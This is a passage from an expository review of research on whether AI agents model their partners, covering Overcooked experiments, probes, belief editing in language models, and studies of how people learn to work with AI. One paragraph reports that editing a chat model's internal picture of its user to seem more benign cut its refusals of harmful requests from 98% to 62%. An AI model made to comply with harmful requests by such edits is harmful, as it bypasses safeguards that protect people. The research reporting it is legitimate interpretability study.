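| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two other kitchens, agents with the usual training already did about as well with strangers as with themselves. In these three, scores with strangers rose by 40% to 137%. But the agents had still trained only with themselves, so their training didn't reward learning how partners differ.

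Gessler and colleagues illustrate the point with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always name the animal from the bulb, whoever Alice is. Pairs that trained together failed with new partners because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random named the animal correctly with every partner, without having learned anything about any of them.

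A high average score with many partners is weak evidence that an agent models each partner. A better test would use a task in which the right action depends on who the partner is.

### An agent that gives its partner a job

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) divided the work in Overcooked into preparing ingredients and serving soup. They gave each partner a separate speed for each job, set by the number of time steps the partner had to wait between actions. The waiting times came from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The agent couldn't see these numbers, but at every step it could decide which job its partner worked on.

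With a partner who waits one step between ingredient actions and nine between serving actions, the agent should get the partner to fill the pots and serve the soup itself. If the partner's delays are reversed, the agent should fill the pots and leave the serving to the partner. A faster agent tended to settle on a policy that ignored the partner, presumably because it could do most of the work alone.

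The agent was a small recurrent network whose only memory was an internal state carried from each moment to the next. Neither its design nor its training explicitly required it to represent its partner. It learned from the shared reward for delivered soup, plus some extra reward early on for steps such as putting an onion in the pot.

In five kitchens, this agent scored higher with the test partners than both an agent without memory and a recurrent agent trained with only one partner. The second comparison is less informative because an agent that has met only one partner has also seen fewer kitchen situations, and Gessler and colleagues showed that unfamiliar situations alone can ruin an agent's play. Two of the five test speeds also occurred in training, so the test partners weren't entirely new. The researchers kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so the results show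 what such agents can learn but may not be typical.

The division of work is better evidence that the agent learned what its partner could do. Partners spent more time on the job they were faster at, and this tendency was stronger with the agent that had trained with varied partners than with the comparison agents. An agent with a fixed policy can't produce that pattern, because it would give every partner the same job.

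The researchers then swapped the agent's partner halfway through tests lasting 600 steps. The first partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. Its replacement had the opposite strengths, and the agent received no signal of the change or reset of its internal state. Soup production recovered after the swap in all three kitchens where they tried this. The agent had mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients, but it mostly assigned the second to serving. Its internal states also moved towards those seen in games played entirely with the second kind of partner.

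In training, this agent's partner changed at an unpredictable moment in about half of the episodes. The agent may have learned a simple rule, such as leaving the partner on its current job while soup keeps coming and trying the other job when production slows. Such a rule would let the agent recover from a swap without estimating either speed. The agent would still respond to its particular partner, unlike a fixed policy, but would need to remember very little about that partner.

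### Agents that couldn't see their partners

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues removed the agent's view of the kitchen, so its only inputs were its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Its partners prepared ingredients, and their competence ranged from always acting sensibly to acting entirely at random.

The "blind" agent trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a blind agent without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents can model their partners from their own experience and the reward alone.

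The scores show that memory and varied training help, but they don't establish what the agent remembers. A cook who can't see the pot could track how long ago soup last came out and fetch onions if it has been too long. This would work with both good and bad partners, even though the cook would be tracking the soup rather than the partner.

### What a probe can show

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether the sighted agents' memory contained the partner's two speeds by training probes to read them from the agents' internal states. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent gained experience with its partner, as expected if the information came from the interaction.

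The probes worked best on the agent that had trained with varied partners and could choose their jobs, and much less well on an agent that had met the same range of partners but couldn't choose their jobs. The researchers infer that agents learn about their partners when they can use the information, which is what "only when it matters" means in the paper's title.

The comparison is imperfect because the agents had different chances to observe their partners. The agent that couldn't direct its partner saw the partner do one job for the first half of an episode and the other job afterwards, so before the switch it had no direct evidence of the partner's speed at the second job. An agent that could direct its partner could try it at both jobs early on, so it may have had more to remember as well as more reason to remember it.

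The probes could also predict partners' speeds from the memory of the agent that had trained with one partner, less accurately than for the best agent but more accurately than for the one that couldn't direct anybody. Training with one partner didn't require the agent to tell partners apart, so its memory probably reflects speed by accident. For instance, if its memory tracks how full the pot is, a probe can estimate how fast the partner fills pots, even if the agent never uses that information.

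The researchers also tested the probes only on partners that had appeared in the training data. For each of 46 partners, they recorded 20 episodes in each kitchen, trained the probes on 16 and tested them on the other four. A probe could therefore have learned to recognize the traces of these 46 partners without finding a general code for speed. Leaving some partners out of the training data and testing the probes on them would have checked this.

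Researchers may be able to read a fact from a network even if the network doesn't use it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) therefore recommends also replacing part of the internal activity with activity from another input and checking whether behaviour changes accordingly. It cites a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Researchers could read the network's moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal state and change them by altering that state.

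Even when a model clearly represents a distinction internally, changing that representation may not be enough to determine what the model does. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a language model trained on a board game came to represent positions where X moves next differently from positions where O does. Shifting its internal activity from one pattern to the other didn't by itself determine the move.

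Making partner information easier to read doesn't reliably improve play. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) reports an Overcooked experiment with recurring partners, in which an extra training objective made the partners' behaviour easier for a probe to read. With the full history, scores with familiar partners rose in all three training runs, by 4.4, 0.7 and 0.6 points. With partners held out of training, scores rose by 9.3 and 0.7 points in two runs and fell by 13.3 in the third.

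Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't alter their agent's internal state, but they suggest starting an agent with the memory left over from an earlier episode with the same partner and seeing whether it adapts faster than an agent starting fresh. It would also be useful to try a memory from a different partner. If that memory made the agent give the new partner the old partner's job, the agent would evidently be using what it remembered.

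### Changing a model's picture of its user

Researchers have made this kind of change in language models. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to predict sequences produced by interacting agents and kept information about each agent in a separate part of their internal activity. Replacing the belief about one agent closed about 98% of the gap between the model's original predictions and those Bayes' rule would give for the new belief. This is strong evidence that the models used their beliefs to predict, but they didn't have to choose actions to suit a partner.

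Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used a similar approach to study what chat models assume about their users. They had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their income, education or whether they trust AI. They then gave the same questions to a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. The second copy received only a list of 128 numbers from the first, and the researchers trained the link between the two copies until the second gave the same answers as the first. The numbers therefore had to contain what the model believed about the user, in a form that could affect the model.

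The researchers could change the belief by changing the numbers. In the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of the targeted answers about the user. A similar edit to the model's ordinary internal activity changed 21%, and a random edit changed 13%. Answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time, so the edits weren't precise.

Editing the model's picture of the user to be more benign also cut its refusals from 98% to 62% on the same set of harmful requests. Random edits and an edit to the user's perceived gender had much weaker effects. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports an effect more directly related to audience design. Strengthening an internal direction for expertise in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models raised the reading level of their answers, and weakening it lowered the level.

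Some language models form a picture of the user and act on it. But this picture consists of broad types, such as "university-educated" or "sceptical of AI", and Holmov and colleagues found that most of it was a default user whom the model assumed in nearly every conversation. A director in a tangram game needs more specific information, such as that its partner misunderstood "parallelogram" two rounds ago. Nobody seems to have made the same kind of edit to information like this.

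A model's picture of its user may also be wrong, and may not improve as they interact. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a display that showed people what a chatbot assumed about their age, gender and education. The chatbot's guesses about men became more accurate over the conversation, while its guesses about women hardly improved.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that the same internal edit could push a model's answers one way with an empty prompt and the opposite way after a long conversation. An edit that makes a director treat its partner as a beginner in round 1 might therefore have a different effect in round 5, so researchers would have to test it in both rounds.

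### A language model that has to find out what its partner can cook

Researchers can vary whether knowledge of the partner matters even without access to a model's internal activity. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model from 2026, in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. A barrier divides the kitchen, and every dish needs one ingredient from each side. The two cooks must choose the same recipe without talking.

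In one setting, every partner could make every dish. In the other, each partner could make only two of the six dishes, and the model wasn't told which. All of these partners adapted to the other cook. The model played five episodes in a row with each partner and received a log of the earlier ones, including what each cook had picked up, chopped and delivered. The researchers cleared this log before each new partner. The model chose from a short list of actions, such as picking up an ingredient or waiting, and software worked out the individual movements.

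| | Every partner can make everything | Each partner can make two dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 3 | 6 |
| Size of kitchen | 7 × 8 | 7 × 11 |
| Time limit | 40 steps | 80 steps |
| Success, first episode | 87% | 16% |
| Success, fifth episode | 92% | 46% |
| Success, all episodes | 89% | 33% |

The rise from 16% to 46% is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 87% to 92% could easily be. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the model needs repeated episodes with a partner to learn what that partner can do.

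The large gain came with partners who could make only some things, which suggests that the model was learning what they could do. A rising curve alone wouldn't support this, because the model might simply have been getting used to the kitchen. But that kind of practice should also help with a partner who can make anything. With such a partner, the model can pick a recipe and let the partner follow, so it has little to gain from learning about the partner.

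The two kitchens also differed in size, number of recipes and time limit, so there was more to learn in the harder one. But the model succeeded every time in both kitchens when paired with simpler partners who each stuck to one recipe. It could evidently cook in both from the start, so unfamiliarity with the kitchen probably doesn't explain much of the rise.

Differences in room for improvement are harder to dismiss. A model that starts at 87% can gain at most 13 points. Success rose by 5 points in the easier setting and 30 in the harder one, but failures fell by a little over a third in both, from 13% to 8% and from 84% to 54%. The reduction in the easier setting may be due to chance, but the contrast between the settings depends partly on whether we count successes or failures.

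The partners may also have produced some of the gain, because they too kept a memory of the earlier episodes. Biswas and colleagues didn't hold the partners' behaviour constant.

Finally, the log makes a very simple strategy possible. Suppose an agent picks one of the six recipes at random, keeps it if it works and otherwise tries one it hasn't tried yet. If every dish the partner can make gets delivered, the chances of success over five episodes are

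1/3, 3/5, 4/5, 14/15 and 1

This agent would go from 33% to 100% by trial and error, without any idea of what kind of partner it had. GPT-6.1 improved much less, partly because it had to coordinate with a partner who was adapting at the same time. The comparison therefore favors the simple strategy, but it shows that a rise as large as GPT-6.1's doesn't require much insight into the partner. Giving GPT-6.1 a log from a different partner would show how much it depended on its own partner's history. If its success rate in the fifth episode stayed at 46%, the gain would have to come from the partner's own learning or from general practice.

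### How a trained agent tested its partners

Biswas and colleagues focused mainly on their own agent, which succeeded in 77% of episodes with the partners who could make only two dishes. To train it, they first wrote simple cooks that each stuck to one recipe. Then they trained partners to cooperate with these cooks, and the partners learned to wait until they saw what the other cook was making. Finally, they trained the agent with those partners.

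When its partners could make everything, the agent learned to go first, committing to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of episodes. The partner followed its choice in 84% of those. This strategy works well without any knowledge of the partner, so GPT-6.1's 89% in the same setting is weak evidence that it models its partner.

With the limited partners, the agent learned a sort of test, in which it picked up one ingredient and held it. A partner that could use the ingredient typically fetched the matching one after 12 steps, compared with 29 for one that couldn't. In 61% of the episodes where the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to something the partner could make. Only 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded, and none succeeded without one. The agent was therefore using the partner's reaction to choose its next action, though often too late or not at all.

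Some of the comparison agents had extra training in predicting the partner's actions or in recognizing which training partner they had. Two of these succeeded in 41% and 38% of episodes with the limited partners. They may have done poorly because they had trained only with cooks who stuck to one recipe, rather than because predicting a partner is of little use. In the setting where every partner could make everything, both agents improved greatly when they trained with partners who adapted.

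The staged agent also did better with 25 human partners, delivering a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for one of these agents. Its success rate tended to rise over five episodes while the other agent's stayed flat, although the people were also learning about the agent.

### An agent that notices when its partner changes jobs

Designers can build a partner model into an agent instead of waiting for one to emerge. They can then inspect the agent's estimate of its partner and measure whether it helps. Such systems show how much a partner model helps, but they don't show that language models form one on their own.

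Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, combined a language model, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with a small separate program that tracks what the partner is doing. The language model chooses the agent's next job. The program keeps a probability for each job the partner might be working on and updates it after watching the partner move:

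new belief in a job ∝ old belief × chance of the first move given that job × chance of the second move × …

The program forms its prior belief by counting the jobs the partner has already finished in the episode and adding one to each count, so that no job starts at zero. It estimates the chances by assuming that the partner would do a job the way the agent itself would.

Suppose the partner has finished seven jobs, all chopping, and now takes two steps towards the plates. The probabilities in this example are invented.

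| Job | Count plus one | Old belief | Chance of the two steps | Old belief × chance | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopping | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| Plating | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.064 | 0.79 |
| Washing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.11 |

Two steps are enough to overturn a strong expectation. The program also treats them as a contradiction, because they were very unlikely if the partner was still chopping. If the program's old estimate was stable and confident, it interrupts the agent and prompts the language model for a new plan.

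Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, a language-model agent without the tracking program. In an open kitchen, both correctly identified the partner's current job nearly 80% of the time. But when ProAgent was right about the partner's job, 41% of its decisions still didn't fit that job, compared with 20% for the new agent. The difference was smaller in a ring-shaped kitchen (38% against 28%) and smallest in one where the cooks depended on each other completely (47% against 42%).

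Rewards in the open kitchen roughly doubled with partners who favoured plating and washing, from 732 to 1,533 with GPT-4o. Rewards were slightly lower than ProAgent's with partners who favoured chopping and filling pots (337 against 388), and results varied a lot from game to game. In the kitchen where the cooks depended on each other, every language-model agent earned almost nothing. Agents trained specifically for the game did better in most settings.

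The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. With the partners who favoured plating and washing, the full system earned a reward of 1,533. The reward fell to 1,190 when the language model still received the belief in its prompt but nothing interrupted its plans, and to 1,405 when the interruptions stayed but the belief was removed from the prompt. Much of the benefit therefore came from reconsidering the plan at the right moment, which fits the earlier evidence that models don't always act on what they can predict.

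Frequent replanning worked almost as well as well-timed replanning. An agent that received the belief and made a new plan every ten steps earned 1,490, but it needed 43 new plans per episode, while the full system needed two. In this case, detecting contradictions mainly saved calls to the language model. The system also stores little information about the partner as an individual. It mostly tracks what the partner is doing at the moment, and its only lasting record of the partner is the counts of finished jobs.

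### Estimating abilities that carry over to new tasks

Knowing what a partner can do stays useful for longer than knowing its current job. Someone who can't reach the top shelf in one task won't be able to reach it in the next. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, built an agent that estimates a partner's abilities in one task and uses those estimates to plan the next.

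The agent represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as being able to chop or to handle tomatoes. After each task, it draws 500 possible lists and simulates how the two of them would have done the task if that list were true. It accepts a list if the simulation is close enough to what actually happened. Its belief in an ability is then

accepted lists that include the ability ÷ all accepted lists so far

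Suppose the agent accepts four lists after the first task, and three of them include delivering dishes among the partner's abilities. The agent's belief that the partner can deliver dishes is then 3/4 = 0.75, so it plans for the partner to deliver them. After the second task, the agent accepts six more lists, and only one includes delivering. The belief falls to (3 + 1)/(4 + 6) = 0.4. Since this is below one half, the agent now plans to deliver the dishes itself, whichever kitchen it is in.

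In a simulated household, an agent estimated which of 20 abilities its simulated partner had, and its estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The partner could correct the agent whenever the agent's action conflicted with the partner's plan. At first, the partner corrected about 75% of actions. After five tasks, a partner who could do nearly everything corrected less than 30%, and one who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom corrected less than 5%.

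Overcooked was harder, and after five tasks the agent was wrong about roughly two of the partner's ten abilities. But it stopped assigning many of the jobs the partner couldn't do, and it made more workable plans for combinations of kitchen and recipe it hadn't yet tried with that partner. The same kind of transfer separates the partner-tracking director from the copying one in the tangram example.

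But with two of the three kinds of partner, the number of corrections hardly fell. Tisnikar and colleagues explain that several plans can work equally well in Overcooked, so knowing a partner's abilities isn't enough to predict what it will do. Two cooks who can both chop and serve still have to agree on who does which, and a list of their abilities doesn't include their habits or preferences.

This problem was worse with human players. The researchers recorded 225 games by 15 people, each playing with certain abilities switched off, and tried to infer from the recordings which abilities each player had. The original method got 46% to 75% of the abilities wrong, while random guessing would get about half wrong. It simulated one plan for each possible list of abilities and compared it with the person's game. People seldom followed that plan, so the recordings often provided no useful evidence.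 A second version simulated up to 50 plans for each list and accepted the list if any of them resembled the person's game, which reduced the errors to between 27% and 39%. The assistant in these recordings followed a fixed policy, so it's still unknown whether people would work better with an agent that used the estimates.

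## How much of the gain comes from the human?

An agent with a fixed policy can't learn anything about the person it works with. If the pair still improves over repeated rounds, all of the improvement comes from the person learning how to work with the agent.

Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, had people play 20 episodes of Overcooked with an agent that had trained by playing with copies of itself. The agent's policy stayed fixed throughout, so it could react to the state of the kitchen but couldn't learn from the player.

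In the first study, 91 people played with the agent at its own speed of one action per frame. In the second, 85 other people played with the same agent slowed to a human pace. The researchers compared these mixed pairs with 62 pairs of people and with pairs of agents:

score = soups delivered by mixed pairs ÷ soups delivered by human pairs or agent pairs, whichever did better

The score was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human pace. In both studies, mixed pairs delivered less soup than either human pairs or agent pairs.

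The rise in the score exaggerates how much slowing the agent helped, because the agent pairs also slowed down. Agent pairs outperformed human pairs at full speed but only equalled them at human pace. If a full-speed agent pair delivered five times as many soups as a human pair, a score of 0.13 would mean that mixed pairs delivered 65% as many soups as human pairs, which isn't far below 75%.

The division of work also changed with the agent's speed. At full speed, people did more of every job than the agent did. At human pace, the agent concentrated on putting onions in the pot, and people did more of the plating and delivering. The agent's policy was the same at both speeds, though an observer might have concluded that the slower agent had learned what its partner was good at. Roessling and colleagues point out that the agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so slowing it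 down also made the game more like its training.

The study reports averages over all 20 episodes, which can't show whether pairs improved with experience. McDonald and Gonzalez, who both worked on it, published results for each episode in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026). Eighteen human pairs improved steadily over 20 episodes. Another 23 people each played with a fixed agent, and these teams delivered about as many dishes at the end as at the start, although the people carried a growing share of the dishes to the counter themselves.

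McDonald and Gonzalez think people kept learning, but that this didn't show in the total because the agent could do most of the work alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed pairs had room to improve. Two agents together delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, and the mixed pairs delivered clearly fewer. People may also have preferred delivering dishes to fetching onions. Either way, a person can change how they work with an agent without changing the pair's score.

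### Gains with partners that can't learn

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), people who played Overcooked with trained agents scored higher the more games they played. About half of them called themselves novices at the game, so ordinary practice probably explains much of the gain.

In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) varied whether the partner could adapt. They used a version of the card game The Mind, in which two players hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and must play them all in ascending order without communicating. The only clue is how long a player waits, since a player who waits a long time probably has no low cards. Each of 150 people played ten levels with one of five simple programs, and both players got one more card at each new level.

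Two of the programs adjusted to the person's pace. They started with a tempo of 0.5 seconds per card number and updated it after every card:

new tempo = 0.7 × old tempo + 0.3 × (seconds since the last card ÷ difference between the two cards)

If someone plays the 40 six seconds after the 20, the observed tempo is 6/20 = 0.3, and the program's tempo falls from 0.5 to 0.44. These programs have a very small partner model, because they infer only one fact about the person and act on it. Two other programs kept the same tempo throughout, and the fifth decided at random each second whether to play.

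People's success rose over the game with all five programs. Three of the programs couldn't learn, so with them the rise must have come from the people or from differences between the levels. Success rose even with the random program, which suggests that people were partly just getting better at the game.

Yang and colleagues also tested language models, including GPT-6 Astra, with the same five programs. The strongest models succeeded at least as often as people, but none adapted efficiently to its partner as the game went on.

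*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found a similar contrast between groups made up only of people and groups made up only of language models. Each group played a coordination game five times. When the feedback gave only a direction, human groups needed on average 0.91 fewer rounds with each new game. Groups of language models improved less, and how much they improved depended on the model and prompt. So when a person and a language model improve together, the person is more likely to be the source of the gain, but this still has to be checked.

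### Do people get the chance to learn?

People can only learn when to rely on an AI if they find out when it was right, but most experiments on human-AI teams don't tell them. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies of tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that only ten had conditions in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice beforehand.

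The table shows "synergy", the difference in performance between the human-AI team and the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. A negative value means the team did worse. The last two rows cover only experiments in which the AI explained its advice.

| Condition | Results | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
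| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Synergy was about 0.60 higher with feedback than without (interval 0 to 0.94) when the AI explained its advice, but feedback made no clear difference when it didn't. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is.

The evidence that people learned is less direct than it appears from these figures. None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, and the 24 results with both feedback and explanations come from only four studies. Synergy is averaged over a whole session, so it doesn't show whether people improved during it. In the three data sets where Berger and colleagues could follow individual decisions, people learned to go along with a better-performing AI only when they had informative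 signals.

Players in repeated reference games usually find out which choices were right, so they have a chance to learn about their AI partner. People often don't get that feedback in everyday conversations with chatbots. In *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Max Planck Neuroscience's October press release on the paper's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Stefan Herzog warns that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and are no substitute for independent feedback.

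### Whose theory of mind?

Some people get much more out of the same AI than others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied 667 people who answered questions in subjects such as maths, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both since replaced by newer models.

They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. Each person gets one ability for working alone, θ, and another for working with AI, κ. In a simplified version, if *b* is the difficulty of a question,

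chance of a right answer alone = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

and κ replaces θ when the person has AI help. Suppose Ana and Ben both have θ = 0 and face a question with *b* = 0.5. Alone, each has a 38% chance of getting it right. If Ana's κ is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.7, their chances with AI are 73% and 55%. A test of how well they work alone would miss this difference.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that modelling two separate abilities instead of one improved a measure of predictive accuracy by about five standard errors.

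According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people working alone got about 56% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. People gained a lot even from Llama, which scored lower than they did. They also improved on questions the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

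People who were better at working out and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but did no better than others when working alone. Northeastern University gives examples of how this might work. Some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without saying what it was. Others said they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

This result depends on the human's theory of mind. When a person tells the chatbot what she needs, it can give her a suitable answer without inferring anything about her. The pair does better because she has a good idea of what information the AI has and lacks. The same could happen in a reference game if a human director realizes that GPT-5 interprets descriptions that mention triangles more accurately than ones that mention ice skaters.

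Riedl and Rosas go further and describe the pair as a system "in which only the human adapts". They argue that if the AI were adapting too, results would have varied more from question to question. But they acknowledge that with a single AI partner, they can't isolate an effect specific to each pair. The description also seems too strong, since a chatbot that simplifies its explanation on request has still adapted to the user in that conversation.

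They also report that AI gave no benefit to people who scored zero on theory of mind. The estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a sizeable benefit or harm is still possible. The evidence that perspective-taking helps is stronger than the evidence that people without it get nothing from AI.

### Adjusting to how a model plays

People may also adjust by doing less and letting the model adapt to them. In *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025), 20 people played a word-matching game with each other and with GPT-4o. In each round, both players write down a word at the same time and then see each other's word. They can't reuse any word, and the game ends when they write the same one or after 16 rounds.

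Successful games took an average of 6.4 rounds between two people and 8.4 between a person and GPT-4o. Players found a common word in a similar share of games, 78% and 72% respectively. The researchers also scored how closely each word related to the two words from the previous round. People chose words less related to their partner's last word when playing with GPT-4o than with another person, but how closely their words related to their own last word didn't differ significantly.

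Cazalets and colleagues suggest that people noticed GPT-4o moving towards their words more than a person would, so they stayed where they were and let it come. One of their games shows why that could be sensible:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | sunshine | stairs | step | dark | loft | hatch | door |
| GPT-4o | cellar | rays | basement | ladder | shadow | attic | door |

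In round 2, the person moved from "sunshine" towards the cellar with "stairs", while GPT-4o moved from the cellar towards the sunshine with "rays", so they swapped places. Much the same happened in rounds 4 and 5. When both players adapt fully to each other, they can keep missing each other, so the pair may do better if only one of them moves.

A simpler explanation for the lower relatedness score could be that GPT-4o tends to choose words that are hard to connect to anything. People's next words would then be less related to them whatever strategy people use. The researchers mention differences in vocabulary as a possible reason for the slower games, but it is hard to tell how much these differences matter with only 20 participants.

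In some games, the researchers also told players that their human partner was an AI, or that their AI partner was human. This made no significant difference to how long successful games took or which words people chose. People seem to have responded to what their partner did rather than to what they believed it was. However, in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI teammate did worse than all-human teams, even though a human expert was secretly controlling that teammate. Beliefs may matter more when a task is demanding and people have to decide how far to trust a teammate, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

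Adapting to an AI also doesn't guarantee success. In the basket game, human directors shortened their descriptions for GPT-5.2, but the pairs did not become more accurate.

### Dividing a gain between two partners

Yang and colleagues chose not to pair people with each other because when both players adapt, it is hard to tell who is adapting to whom. One way to find out is to prevent each partner in turn from building up experience.

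In an invented example, an AI director and a human matcher, Mia, play five rounds with the same tangrams, and their accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. Researchers then run three other versions of the game. In the first, they erase the AI's history before every round, so only Mia can learn. In the second, they keep the AI's history but bring in a new matcher every round. In the third, they erase the history and change the matcher every round.

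| Version | Who can learn | Round 1 | Round 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Both | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| AI's history erased | Mia | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Human replaced | AI | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Both changes | Neither | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The last row detects gains that need no learning, for instance because the later rounds happen to be easier. Here there are none. Mia's learning alone accounts for 20 points and the AI's for 10, which leaves part of the gain unexplained:

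interaction = 40 − 20 − 10 + 0 = 10 points

These 10 points appear only when both partners keep their experience. The AI may call a figure "the ice skater" in round 5 because that name worked earlier, and Mia may find the card because she remembers the name. Without its history, the AI has no record of that name, and a new matcher in Mia's place would never have heard it.

The original pair loses 20 points when the AI's history is erased and 30 when Mia is replaced. These losses add up to 50 points, although the pair gained only 40, because both include the same 10-point interaction. There is no uniquely correct way to divide that interaction. Splitting it equally would give Mia 25 points and the AI 15, but this is an accounting convention and doesn't measure what either of them learned.

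The interaction can also be negative. If Mia's adaptation alone gained 35 points and the AI's alone gained 30, but both together gained only 40, the interaction would be −25 points. This could happen because either partner's adaptation is nearly enough by itself, or because their adaptations conflict, as in the word game. It could also happen because accuracy can't exceed 100%. From a start of 50%, two separate gains of 30 points would add up to 110%, so the interaction must be −10 points or lower.

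The AI's 10 points don't measure how well it models Mia, because in that version it meets a new person every round and can gain only from what it has learned about the pictures and about people in general. Its history could lower its score if it keeps using names that only earlier matchers knew. What it knows about Mia can help only when she is there, so that benefit would show up in the interaction.

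A positive interaction doesn't prove that the AI knows anything about Mia, because a director that only copied what had worked before would also produce one.

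## What evidence would separate partner modelling from learned style?

To find out why a pair improved, researchers have to change something about the game and check which explanation predicted the result.

Suppose an AI director has played five rounds with Mia. Its descriptions have become shorter, and she finds more of the figures. The table shows what each rival explanation predicts for the director's descriptions or the pair's gain when researchers make one change, assuming that explanation is the only cause.

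| Cause of the gain | New partner, equally practised | Another pair's history | Invented label | Partner's ability changes midway | Price on words | Matcher from another model family | Two listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Short, few errors | Short, few errors | Not used | No response | Shorter for everyone | Gain remains | Same words for both |
| Learned style | Short, more errors | Short | Not used | No response | Shorter for everyone | Gain shrinks | Same words for both |
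| Copying earlier text | Short, more errors | Uses the other pair's names | Used with anyone | Drops failed phrases one by one | No clear change | Gain returns with feedback | Same words for both |
| Adaptation by the human | Same words, more errors | Same words, few errors | Not used | Same words, human adjusts | Same words | Depends on the new matcher | Same words for both |
| Partner model | Longer, few errors | Long | Used only with those who learned it | Drops everything that needs the lost ability | Shorter once the partner is ready | Gain returns with feedback | Short for one, long for the other |

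Real pairs probably combine several of these causes, so one column will rarely settle the matter.

### A new partner with the same practice

The simplest change is to replace Mia with Tom, who has played just as many rounds with the same figures but with a different director. Researchers can arrange this by running two pairs side by side and swapping their matchers. If Tom were a beginner, he might need longer descriptions just because tangrams were new to him. The comparison then gives

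partner-specific gain = performance with the familiar partner − performance with an equally practised new partner

For word counts, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. Suppose the director's descriptions fall from 20 words to 6 with Mia but are 14 words long with Tom. Of the 14 words saved with Mia, 14 − 6 = 8 are specific to her. The director also saves the other 6 with Tom, so practice or a learned style could explain those.

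Galati and Brennan (2010) used a similar control with people. In 20 groups of three, a speaker told the same cartoon story twice to one listener and once to another, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the speaker's practice from that of the listener's needs. According to *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia*, speakers use fewer words and mention fewer events when they repeat a story to a familiar listener than when they tell it to a new one. But in *Controlling the Intelligibility of Referring Expressions in Dialogue*, a study by Bard, Anderson and colleagues, speakers who named landmarks on a map to two listeners in turn pronounced the names less clearly the second time, even though the listener was new.

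Word counts need to be read together with accuracy. Here are two invented directors that do equally well with Mia:

| Director | With Mia | With Tom | Partner-specific gain in words | Partner-specific gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
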